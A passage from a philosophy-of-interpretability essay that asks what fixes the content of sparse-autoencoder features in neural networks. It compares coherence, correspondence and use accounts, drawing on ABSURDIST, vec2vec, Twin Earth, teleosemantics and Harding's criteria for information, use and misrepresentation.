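In a small example, the English words "cat", "dog" and "shark" have the distances cat–dog 4, cat–shark 7 and dog–shark 9, and the German words *Katze*, *Hund* and *Hai* have the same distances. Every possible match starts at a strength of exactly 0.5, and the weights are 0.4 for relations and 0.6 for rivals, as in Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations. "Shark" and *Hai* both have distances 7 and 9, so their support R is 0.57. "Shark" and *Katze* have only the 7 in common, so their support is 0.30. After one round, the correct match has fallen to 0.46 and the wrong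 one to 0.41. The wrong matches keep falling faster, and after a few rounds they are weak enough for the correct matches to start rising. Each correct match that rises adds support to the others.

For the main simulations, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a square and made a second system by copying the points and shifting each a little. They ran every condition 1,000 times with no outside evidence. The noise in the table is the typical shift as a percentage of the square's width.

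| Noise | Concepts per system | Runs with every match correct | Expected from random one-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | under 50% | 17% |
| 0.3% | 5 | 74% | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 92% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.6% | 3 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.6% | 15 | 17% | less than one in a trillion |

At the lower noise level, larger systems were easier to match, even though they allow far more incorrect matches. With more concepts, each one has a more distinctive pattern of distances to the others. The method also handled partly overlapping systems. When only three of four concepts had a good counterpart, it matched those three and left the fourth unmatched.

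These results support the idea that relations can identify concepts, but the noise levels are tiny. Doubling the noise from 0.3% to 0.6% cut the success rate for 15 concepts from 92% to 17%, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. The formula may be part of the reason for the drop, since the exponential is already below 1% when two distances differ by five units on a scale of 1,000.

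A little outside information greatly improved the matching. With 15 concepts and 0.6% noise, an average of 31% of matches were correct without it. Goldstone and Rogosky then set one correct match to full strength at the start, as if someone had pointed to an object and named it in both languages. If this had fixed only that pair, the average could have risen to at most 35.6%. It rose much more, because the fixed pair provided evidence about all the others. In another simulation, with ten concepts, relations alone worked better than outside evidence alone, and an equal mixture worked better than either, even with the same total weight on evidence.

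Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that relations and external grounding reinforce each other. They also note that ABSURDIST can match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's without revealing that either concept has anything to do with mushrooms, a limit that matters for dictionaries.

### Can two different systems share a concept?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that the conceptual web makes shared concepts impossible. If the meaning of a word depends on its relations to all the others, any change in the web changes every meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Meaning Holism* (2014, revised 2026) gives the example of learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo. Most people would say they had learned something about elephants, not that they now meant something new by "elephant". On the web account, two people who differed in a single belief would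 also mean different things by all their words, so they couldn't disagree.

Applied to dictionaries, the objection is that adding one feature would turn all the old ones into new features, and that no two models could ever share a feature.

Fodor thought the natural reply, that the systems need only be similar, was circular. Two people's concepts of George Washington might count as similar because the two share most of their beliefs about him, such as the belief that he was a president. But to share that belief, they must already share the concept of a president.

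Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, avoid the circularity by comparing distances instead of beliefs. They give the same m inputs to two networks, compute the m(m − 1)/2 distances between each network's activation vectors, and correlate the two lists of distances. The networks can differ in how many dimensions they have and in what those dimensions mean.

They tested this on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four numerical codes, as if different species had different eyes. Five networks trained on the same code, from different random starting points, had internal distances that correlated above 0.87. Across codes, the correlations were above 0.8 for networks trained on any two of three codes. Learning partly explains this similarity, because one of those three codes correlated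 at only about 0.6 with the other two before any network had processed it. The fourth code, which numbered the samples, gave somewhat lower correlations.

So we can measure how similar two networks' structures are without first deciding which concepts they share. However, Laakso and Cottrell already knew which point in one network matched which point in the other, because the same colour sample had produced both. All the networks had also learned the same five colour labels. The comparison avoids Fodor's circle by relying on something outside both networks.

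ABSURDIST doesn't need that anchor, and it suggests a better answer to Fodor and Lepore. Goldstone and Rogosky require only that two people's concepts be each other's best match, not that they be literally the same. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't match if John's crocodile concept fits hers better. Similarly, a feature could keep its identity when a dictionary grows if one feature in the larger dictionary clearly plays its old role. Feature splitting is a harder case because several narrower features may match the original equally well.

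### Words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tried the idea on real data instead of random points in a square. They built one system from a large body of text, another from the objects that appear together in images, and a third from audio clips. If cats and dogs turn up in similar sentences and in similar pictures, the two concepts should be neighbours in both systems.

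Roads and Love correlated the similarities among words with the similarities among pictured objects for any proposed pairing of the two. They then checked whether pairings with more correct matches had higher correlations. The relationship was almost perfect, at 0.99, when they used all the concepts that text and images had in common. It was 0.92 for text with audio and for images with audio. For text and images, it again strengthened with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

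This is stronger evidence than the random points, since nobody made one system by copying the other. But Roads and Love started from the correct pairing and sampled pairings with known numbers of errors. They showed that the two systems contain information about how to pair them, which is easier than finding the correct pairing among all possible ones. Most of their analysis also relied on images that people had annotated, so human categories had already shaped the picture system.

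Sometimes an incorrect pairing scored higher than the correct one. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as "pear" and "apple", lowered the correlation by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for a swap between groups, such as "pear" and "violin". Relations therefore identify the group of fruits much more reliably than they distinguish one fruit from another. This is a serious limitation for dictionaries, where disputes are often about neighbouring features, such as "pet plus dog" and "dog".

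### Many coherent systems

The oldest objection to the coherence theory of truth, which Bertrand Russell raised in 1907, is that contradictory statements can each belong to a coherent system. "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" with another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, choosing the largest or simplest system doesn't solve the problem, since nothing rules out two systems being equally large or equally simple.

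The plain and tilted dictionaries are a small example of a near tie. Summed activity favours the plain dictionary over the tilted one, but it favours the merged dictionary even more, so simplicity can break a tie without selecting the features that generated the data.

Coherentists about truth can reasonably reply to Russell that they meant coherence only with a set of propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. A defender of dictionary coherence could similarly choose the features that the network uses. But then the network's computation determines which features are selected, and the proposal becomes the use account.

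Plurality also affects content. Suppose some reshuffling π of a system's members leaves every distance unchanged, so that

$$D(\pi(q),\pi(r)) = D(q,r)$$

for all q and r. If a matching f between this system and another is correct, then reshuffling first and applying f afterwards gives a wrong matching that fits exactly as well. No method that works from distances alone can tell them apart, however much data it has.

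The relations among the five features in the toy model of superposition don't determine which feature is which. The features sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, which has five rotations and five reflections. So ten of the 120 ways to match the features of two such networks preserve every relation. Using outside evidence to match one feature reduces the ten to two, and matching a second leaves one.

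Two concepts can have the same list of distances to the others and still be distinguishable. Goldstone and Rogosky built a system of five points in which two points, A and E, had the same four distances to the rest (187, 278, 333 and 400) in a different order. ABSURDIST still told them apart every time, because the points at those distances were distinguishable. A match remains undecided only if some points can exchange places without changing the system's pattern of distances.

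Exact symmetry is probably rare in language, as Roads and Love's results suggest, but it can occur in a realistic task. Rotating an Othello board by a half turn moves each starting disc to the place of another disc of the same colour and leaves the rules unchanged. It also swaps the squares c4 and f5, so in random legal games everything true of c4 in relation to the other squares is also true of f5 in relation to their rotated counterparts. A trained network may treat the two squares slightly differently by accident, but no relation it learns from the game itself can show which feature is about c4, so we have to look at the moves that go in and come out.

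### Do current models converge?

Large models allow a much larger test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when the models differ in design or when one processes text and another images. They suggest this happens because the models all approximate the same underlying reality. If the hypothesis is true, a coherentist may be able to point to one best system.

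The evidence depends on how one measures similarity between models. A local measure takes an input, finds its nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and counts how many they share. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger models can score highly by chance, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the global trends then largely disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours still matched increasingly well, but the distances between those neighbours did not.

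That correction may be too strict. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the global trend can vanish because the correction is applied to the best score over many layers, and it treats global convergence as an open question. For now the safer conclusion is local agreement, which is less than the coherence account needs. A matching that preserves all distances also preserves all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Neighbour lists therefore leave at least as many matches open as distances do, and usually more.

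*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "the models converge" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences to ignore. Agreement can be trivial if we ignore any linear transformation. With 1,000 texts and 2,000 dimensions, for instance, a linear transformation can usually map one model's activations exactly onto any other set of 1,000 vectors. But if we ignore only rotations, models of different widths will hardly ever agree.

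### Shared dictionaries and translated embeddings

All these measures compare activations. Lan, Torr and colleagues compared the dictionary features themselves in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in another's whose activity on the same tokens was most similar, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the paired features scored 0.70 on a measure of how well their directions line up after linear transformation, against 0.009 for random pairs. The correlation between the distances among features in each model, which is closer to what ABSURDIST relies on, was only 0.195, with random pairs close to zero.

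Those scores typically cover only about 20% of the feature pairs, because Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They also paired features using shared tokens, so they didn't need the features' relations to one another to identify them.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Training encouraged agreement between the models, since each model's code also had to reconstruct the others' activations. But the agreement persisted when features were selected separately for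 each model. Feature descriptions also carried over between models, although training had not directly rewarded this.

Finding one dictionary that works for four models doesn't remove the ambiguity between parents and children. The identity behind that ambiguity holds for any pair of directions, so it holds in every model with the same λ. If the four models share a plain dictionary, they also share a tilted one, and a merged one if the strengths allow it. A dictionary that works for four models may still be closer to the truth than one that works for a single model, but Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

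The most impressive result for the conceptual web comes from *embeddings*, the vectors that some models assign to whole texts so that similar texts lie close together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. It trains on a million embeddings from each model and learns to map them into a common space, and from there into either model's space. One part of the training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings. Other parts require that translating an embedding there and back recover the original, and that translation preserve the similarities between texts.

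A translation counted as correct if its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings came from the right text. Across 20 pairings of models, between 82% and 100% of translations were correct. In six of the pairings, which involved three models all built on BERT, the embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. In the other 14, none matched without translation, so the correct matches there came from structure alone. The task is the same as ABSURDIST's, but with real data and thousands of times as many points.

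Vec2vec's success depended on the kind of text. Jha and colleagues trained it on search questions and the Wikipedia passages that answer them. On hospital records, accuracy fell to around 10% for several pairings and to 1% for one. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. They assumed that both sets of embeddings come from texts in the same language, and therefore that the two systems are about roughly the same things.

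### Agreement about what?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that separately trained models have so much structure in common because they all learn the same sparse table of which objects have which attributes. Each model stores the table with its own directions and strengths. Two objects that share many attributes will then be close together in every good model, while longer distances may differ, which fits the finding that local agreement between models is the more robust kind. As evidence, they found that SAE features often align better across models than the activations they come from. They also found better alignment for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if models learn the table more accurately where they have more data.

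If the proposal is correct, it helps researchers find features, but it doesn't support the coherence account of what makes them right. In the proposal, the table depends only on the data and exists before any model is trained, and models agree because they have all learned it. Their agreement is then evidence that the features match something outside the dictionary.

Agreement between models is also uncertain evidence, since models can share a mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's *disjunction problem* to object that alignment between models doesn't show what the models represent. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is in view and also, in poor light, when a horse is. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Finding a second network with exactly the same pattern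 of activity wouldn't settle which of these the state represents.

The shared structure may also come from the texts rather than from the things they describe. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Words for related things clustered robustly in three models, but true synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. Learning which words occur together explains this pattern better than a shared grasp of meaning does, though the study does not settle the question. Models trained on the same descriptions of streets could all acquire a "sidewalktree" feature, in the same position relative to their other features. To find out whether it stands for trees, sidewalks or the pair, we would need inputs that contain one without the other, or, as Landau and Keren recommend, an account of what later parts of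 the network do with the feature.

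## The correspondence account: a feature is fixed by what it tracks

ABSURDIST could match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's without any information about mushrooms. On the correspondence account, each concept would get its content from a link to mushrooms, which ABSURDIST doesn't use. Likewise, a feature represents horses because it stands in the right relation to horses, and the relations among features can't supply that relation, however orderly they are.

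An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the idea plausible. A photograph of Judy looks equally like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Othello squares c4 and f5 are a similar case, because we can't tell them apart by any pattern of relations.

Many interpretability researchers already think of features this way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition that the model exploits for a task. They recommend separating the *vehicle*, the internal item (such as a direction), from the *content*, what it represents. The correspondence account is mainly a theory of content. To settle which dictionary is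 right, it would also have to pick out the vehicles, which is harder.

### Why internal relations are not enough

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, considers trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more words that need defining. This is very difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language.

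The argument's first premise is that the dictionary relates words only to other words. Its second is that these relations reveal a word's meaning only to someone who knows what some of the other words mean. A learner without a language knows none of these meanings, and so can't learn any from the dictionary.

Vec2vec translates embeddings between models without paired texts, which is an impressive answer to the difficult version of the problem. But we can use the translation to learn what the vectors in one space stand for only if we already know what the vectors in the other stand for.

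A coherentist could reject the second premise by arguing that a large enough web of relations may fit only one part of the world, so that the pattern alone reveals what the words are about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, replies that internal states can be paired with external things in so many ways that, if a structural match were enough, almost any structure would represent a great many others. Even a striking match may be a by-product. The activations that colour words produce in several language models modestly resemble the arrangement of colours in human perception, but the models could be tracking some other structure, such as patterns in how people write about colours.

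Harnad's own solution is to connect some basic words to the senses. A learned detector picks out whatever in a visual image reliably separates horses from things people might confuse with them, and the word "horse" names its output. The word "stripes" names the output of another detector. Someone who then learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise one at first sight. So only some features would need a direct link to the world, and others could inherit a link from them. Harnad also thinks internal relations matter, because a detector's output means nothing until its name can combine with other names in statements.

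A text-only language model has no horse detector of this kind. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. The octopus learns to impersonate one of them, but it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams considers an indirect link, in which the model's states correlate with words and the words correlate with things. But people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone.

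### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argues against two assumptions, which a University of Vermont handout sets out. The first is that grasping a meaning is a "narrow" psychological state, meaning that it doesn't require that anything outside the person exist. The second is that meaning determines *extension*, the set of things a word is true of. His argument doesn't depend on what a learner could work out.

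In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam imagines a planet almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart, an Earthling and his double could have had the same thoughts and feelings. Yet the Earthling's word "water" was true of H₂O, and his double's was true of XYZ. Their narrow states were the same but the extensions of their words differed, so narrow states don't determine extension. If meaning does determine extension, then what is in the head doesn't fix meaning.

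The most doubtful premise is that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. The word may then have covered any clear, drinkable liquid. Putnam replies that people use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the samples they point to, and that scientists may take a long time to discover which liquids are the same. On his view, an Earthling who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken.

Another objection is that bodies contain water, so the doubles can't be exact duplicates. Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids this problem. Putnam can't tell the trees apart and has the same concept of each, but his word "elm" still refers to elms. On a twin planet where the two words were switched, his double's "elm" would refer to beeches.

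Suppose people on the two planets wrote exactly the same texts, and engineers on each planet trained a language model on those texts in the same order, from the same starting weights. The models would be identical, and so would their SAEs. If Putnam's conclusion carries over to networks, the feature labelled "water" could be about H₂O in one model and XYZ in the other. No measure of internal coherence could detect this difference, because the models are the same internally.

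But Twin Earth doesn't help us choose between the plain, tilted and merged dictionaries, since all three are available for both models. A researcher who only wants to predict what the models will write can ignore the difference between the two models, because they write the same things. Some philosophers accept a second kind of content, *narrow content*, which exact duplicates share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that one can accept it alongside content that depends on the surroundings.

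### Content as information

The simplest candidate for the "right relation" is information. On this view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition, on which a state R *indicates* a condition C if C in fact holds and

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

given suitable background conditions. Looser versions require only that R makes C more likely.

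Suppose a network processes 1,000 pictures. One of its features is active on 90 pictures of horses and 10 pictures of cows at night, and inactive on the other 900, none of which shows a horse. When the feature is active, the probability of a horse is 90%, so by Dretske's definition it doesn't indicate "horse", but it does indicate "horse, or cow at night" and "animal". On the looser version, the feature carries information about horses because it raises the probability of a horse from 9% to 90%, but it also carries information about many other things.

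Automated labelling relies on much the same theory, since it scores a label by how well the label predicts the feature's activity. If activity is either on or off, the feature in this example has a correlation of 0.94 with the label "horse" and 1 with "horse, or cow at night". The longer label therefore scores higher, though a labelling model may still output the shorter one. The procedure can count a mismatch only as a fault in the label, not in the feature.

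Finding a feature's strongest correlation doesn't settle what it represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that the believer has been thinking about food than that there is milk. Brain states usually correlate most strongly with other brain states. In a language model, a feature's strongest correlations will often be with tokens or other activations, as with the feature labelled "references to coffee" that fires on the token "coff". Coffee leads people to write about coffee, their writing contains the token, and the token activates the feature. We can't tell from information alone which link in that chain the feature represents.

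### The cow at night

Fodor's disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren raised against attempts to derive content from the similarities between models, also affects the information view. If someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse, the view implies that the state in their head means "horse, or cow at night" and is correct. If a donkey in fog later triggers the same state, its meaning has to include donkeys in fog too, and the state is still correct.

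Wentworth and Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, apply it to interpretability. They imagine an image generator cleaning up a noisy picture of a cow at night. Its horse vector activates, and it fills in the picture as if the animal were a horse. Researchers who listed the inputs that activate the vector would find horses and a few dark cows, and would probably call the vector *polysemantic*, meaning it stands for several unrelated things. But the network may have a single concept, "horse", and sometimes apply it wrongly.

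If a feature responds to both horses and dark cows, researchers could enlarge the dictionary until each had a separate feature with an accurate label. But if the network confuses the two, the larger dictionary would make that mistake harder to notice.

The problem could also lie in the dictionary. A commenter on the dialogue considers a cat feature that fires on raccoons and suggests that the SAE's loss function may have distorted it, while the network's cat detector works perfectly. Absorption is a known distortion of this kind, in which a feature for "starts with S" can miss "short" even when the network represents the letter. So a messy set of examples could come from a mixed network variable, a misapplied concept or a distorted dictionary feature, and we can't tell which from the examples alone. Without another way to tell, people can defend any label by calling the exceptions mistakes.

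One suggestion is that a state's content depends only on what activates it under normal conditions. In good light, only horses activate the horse state, so it means "horse". But *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the same evidence fits "horse in good light". We also need a reason to think the state keeps the same meaning in poor light. And it is hard to decide which conditions are normal without first deciding what the state is meant to detect.

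Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows trigger the horse state only because horses do, so breaking the connection with horses should also break the connection with cows, but not the other way round. Researchers could test this in a network by altering its internal connections, but the result may be inconclusive. Horses and dark cows may activate the feature through the same shape detectors, and disabling those would break both connections without showing which depends on the other.

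### What training selected the feature for

*Teleosemantics* explains mistakes through biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. A stopped heart still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking horses and fail when it responds to a cow. Its content is what it was selected to track, which may differ from what it responds to.

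In Ruth Millikan's version, what a state means depends on the part of the system that uses it, and on what had to be true in the past for that use to succeed. A honeybee's dance sends other bees a certain distance in a certain direction. Such flights helped ancestral hives when there was nectar at the destination, so a particular dance means "nectar 400 metres away, towards the sun", even on a day when the nectar has gone.

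Training selects a network's weights, even though networks don't evolve. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein propose that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in lowering the training loss. They note that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts weights directly towards lower loss. This difference may even help the theory. Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on anything as fine-grained as a particular firing pattern in the brain, but training calculates a separate adjustment for every weight.

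On this account, researchers would need the training data as well as the finished network to find a feature's content, and ideally copies of the network saved during training. For each training example on which the feature fired, they could estimate whether more activity would have lowered or raised the loss. Suppose more activity would have lowered the loss on the 90 horses and raised it on the 10 dark cows. Then training strengthened the feature because of the horses, despite the cows, and the feature means "horse". If more activity would have lowered the loss on the cows too, perhaps because the task was to find large farm animals, "horse, or cow at night" would be a better reading. Wentworth and Petersen recommend looking at selection pressures in this way, although Wentworth doesn't necessarily think function is the right solution and values it mainly for showing that the problem can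 be addressed at all.

The method gives no clear answer when the training data contain no cows at night because, as another commenter points out, selection could not have discouraged the response. The commenter suggests counting the response as a mistake if future selection will correct it. That could work for an animal that keeps learning, but not for a network whose weights no longer change, since it will undergo no further selection.

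Selection also can't separate properties that always occurred together. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water without oxygen. The magnets' function could be to indicate oxygen-free water or to indicate magnetic north. The bacteria reached that water by following north, so their history supports both. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's more general complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. The same problem arises with coffee and the word "coffee" in a text-only model, because the model encountered coffee only as text. Its training rewarded predicting text, and Petersen observes that a model that writes "Santa exists" may be predicting the next words very well. By that standard, the content of its "horse" feature may be closer to "text about horses" than to horses.

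The biggest difficulty in using training history to choose a dictionary is that training never acts on dictionary features, which researchers learn afterwards. We could calculate how activity along any direction, including the one for "cat plus car", would have changed the loss. The plain, tilted and merged dictionaries all describe the same network with the same history. We might be able to use that history to work out what a direction is for once we have chosen it, but it isn't obvious how the history would help us choose. The network also may not contain a tidy horse detector. One commenter imagines a unit for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula". With enough such units, suitably arranged, a network could still recognise every object perfectly.

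### Mistakes as bad predictions

Another commenter rejects the appeal to function and looks at what the observer expects next. Suppose the horse state becomes active and someone then asks the observer what a flashlight will reveal. If they confidently predict a horse and the light reveals a cow, they were wrong. If they think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, then "horse, or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the state meant. On this view, only the predictions that follow from a concept can be right or wrong, not the concept itself.

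Researchers can apply this test to a finished network without its training records. If a feature fires during a story about a cow in a dark field, they can check whether it makes the model predict neighing or mooing. Language models suit this test particularly well because their predictions are probabilities for actual tokens, which researchers can score without a theory of content. Wentworth says that a related comment, which explains beliefs by the observations they lead us to expect, is much closer to his own view.

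However, the test measures what the feature contributes to predictions about text, which may not settle whether the feature is about horses. It also identifies the error from the feature's effects, so the account no longer relies only on the feature's connection with horses.

Shea's theory combines these ideas using two main ingredients, a function and a relation that the system can exploit. The function can come from natural selection, from learning with feedback, or from behaviour that helps an organism persist. The relation can be, for example, a correlation with something outside the system or a structural match. A state's content is the condition whose relation to the state directly explains how the system performs its function.

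Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in particular places. Their activity also correlates with patterns of light on the retina. On Shea's theory, the cells represent places because the correlation with places, not the one with light, explains how the rat finds its way to food. The theory can therefore identify which link in a causal chain the cells represent, which information alone couldn't do. It also uses misrepresentation to explain failure, as when the cells fire for the wrong place and the rat sets off in the wrong direction.

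Shea's account also addresses *Swampman*, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so classical teleosemantics implies that none of his thoughts are about anything. Shea accepts this for the moment of his creation, because Swampman then has no past successes for content to explain. Once Swampman starts learning from his surroundings, his states can acquire content. Landau and Keren conclude that language models may be able to represent things despite having no evolutionary past.

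In the picture example, Shea's theory would favour "horse" if the feature's correlation with horses explains the network's successes and its response to dark cows explains some of its failures. To reach that verdict, we need to know the network's task, what counts as success, and how the feature contributes. Williams and colleagues suggest using Harding's criteria for testing networks to establish the feature's contribution. For a model that only reads and writes text, Williams thinks the main challenge is to find a task in which success depends on anything beyond the text.

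### A list of concepts from outside the dictionary

To compare dictionaries, we need to agree on the right relation and also know which concepts their features should match. If we take the concepts from labels written after looking at the features' examples, almost any dictionary can do well. For example, the merged dictionary's closest feature to "starts with S" perfectly matches "starts with S, except 'short'", and a feature that fires on cats and cars matches "cat or car".

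Making the list longer doesn't solve this. One commenter on the dialogue thinks the cow puzzle arises because the available labels are too narrow, covering real things such as horses but not "looks like a horse at night". With that label added, the feature's activation is no longer an error. But if we can always add a label that fits, we can never find a bad feature. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide a thousand texts into those that activate a feature and those that don't, and a long enough list has a concept for every one. Limiting the list to everyday words creates the opposite problem, because we would then mark down any feature that matches a network variable people have no word for.

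To select a dictionary, then, the correspondence account needs a list of concepts that doesn't come from the dictionary, and a reason for including "tree" but not "sidewalktree". The rules of Othello provide a fairly natural list of board properties, and the alphabet provides a list of first letters. For most of what people write about, it is much less clear what should be on the list.

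## The use account: a feature is fixed by what the network does with it

The correspondence account needed a list of concepts that doesn't come from the dictionary, and on the use account the network supplies it. The right features are the network's variables, meaning the quantities it computes at one point and uses later, regardless of their order or names. "Tree" is a better feature than "sidewalktree" if later layers respond to trees with or without a sidewalk. A variable that no human has a word for counts just as much.

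What the network does with a feature can settle choices that reconstruction leaves open. In the example of words that start with S, the activations are (1,0) for most of those words and (1,1) for "short". The plain, tilted and merged dictionaries all rebuild these activations exactly, but they differ in how active the parent feature is on "short". Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the two activations.

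| Weights of the later neuron | Its input on other words with S | Its input on "short" | Dictionary whose parent feature has these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Plain |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | Tilted |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | Merged |

If the weights are (1,0), the network uses "starts with S", and the merged dictionary is wrong even though it is the sparsest. If they are (1,−1), then "starts with S, except 'short'" is a network variable, and absorption has recovered it. We can't determine which from the activations, because they are the same in every row. In a real network, though, thousands of neurons receive the same activations, and they may weight them differently.

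### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate when they call an internal state useful: the state carries information, the information matters for some task, it is in a format that later stages could use, and the system actually uses it. They use these distinctions to sort existing ideas of representation into three levels.

At level one, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Level two requires information that is relevant to a goal or easy to extract, which researchers usually check with a linear probe. Level three requires an effect on what happens next. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and has to judge their overall direction. Many brain cells carry information about the movement of single dots or clusters. All of them count at level two, since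 the information could help, but only those that contribute to the judgement count at level three.

Automated labelling belongs at level one because it relies only on the inputs that activate a feature. Probes belong at level two, as do comparisons of distances like those Laakso and Cottrell made between colour networks. The use account is a level-three view, and level-three evidence is harder to get. In an informal poll by Baker and colleagues at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody reported the reverse.

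Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, and the third has its own weaknesses. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound has a stored pattern that does almost nothing until they learn the language, so level three misses it. An item's causal role also doesn't settle what it represents. Frogs reportedly strike at cardboard cut-outs that are shaped like worms and move like them. Researchers have known for decades which part of the brain mediates the strike, but they still disagree about whether the cells there stand for "frog food" or "small moving object". The use account is therefore better at picking out the right internal items than at determining what they represent, roughly the opposite of the problem with correspondence.

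### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into tests. Suppose a researcher proposes that a network's activations at some layer represent a property Z, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Harding asks whether the activations carry information about Z, whether the network uses that information for its task, and whether the activations could in principle misrepresent Z. She calls these criteria *information*, *use* and *misrepresentation*, and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a full definition.

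The test for information is a probe that works on new inputs. The information that activations h carry about Z is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9.

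To test whether a network uses information about Z, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the network performs worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit must make the predictions of every accurate and plausible probe for Z less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Linear probes that are no larger than necessary are the natural candidates, though Harding regards the choice as an open problem. A researcher can train only a handful of probes and protect only a limited set of other properties, so the evidence for use can be stronger or weaker.

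The edit must also cause the kind of error we would expect if the network used the feature. Harding gives a referee's example in which a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the edit brings both to 50%, the model was using the number of the subject. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its performance may have fallen, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the edit probably disturbed its information about tense.

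The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the suspicion. We can apply the same test to the cow at night, provided we already know which property to correct.

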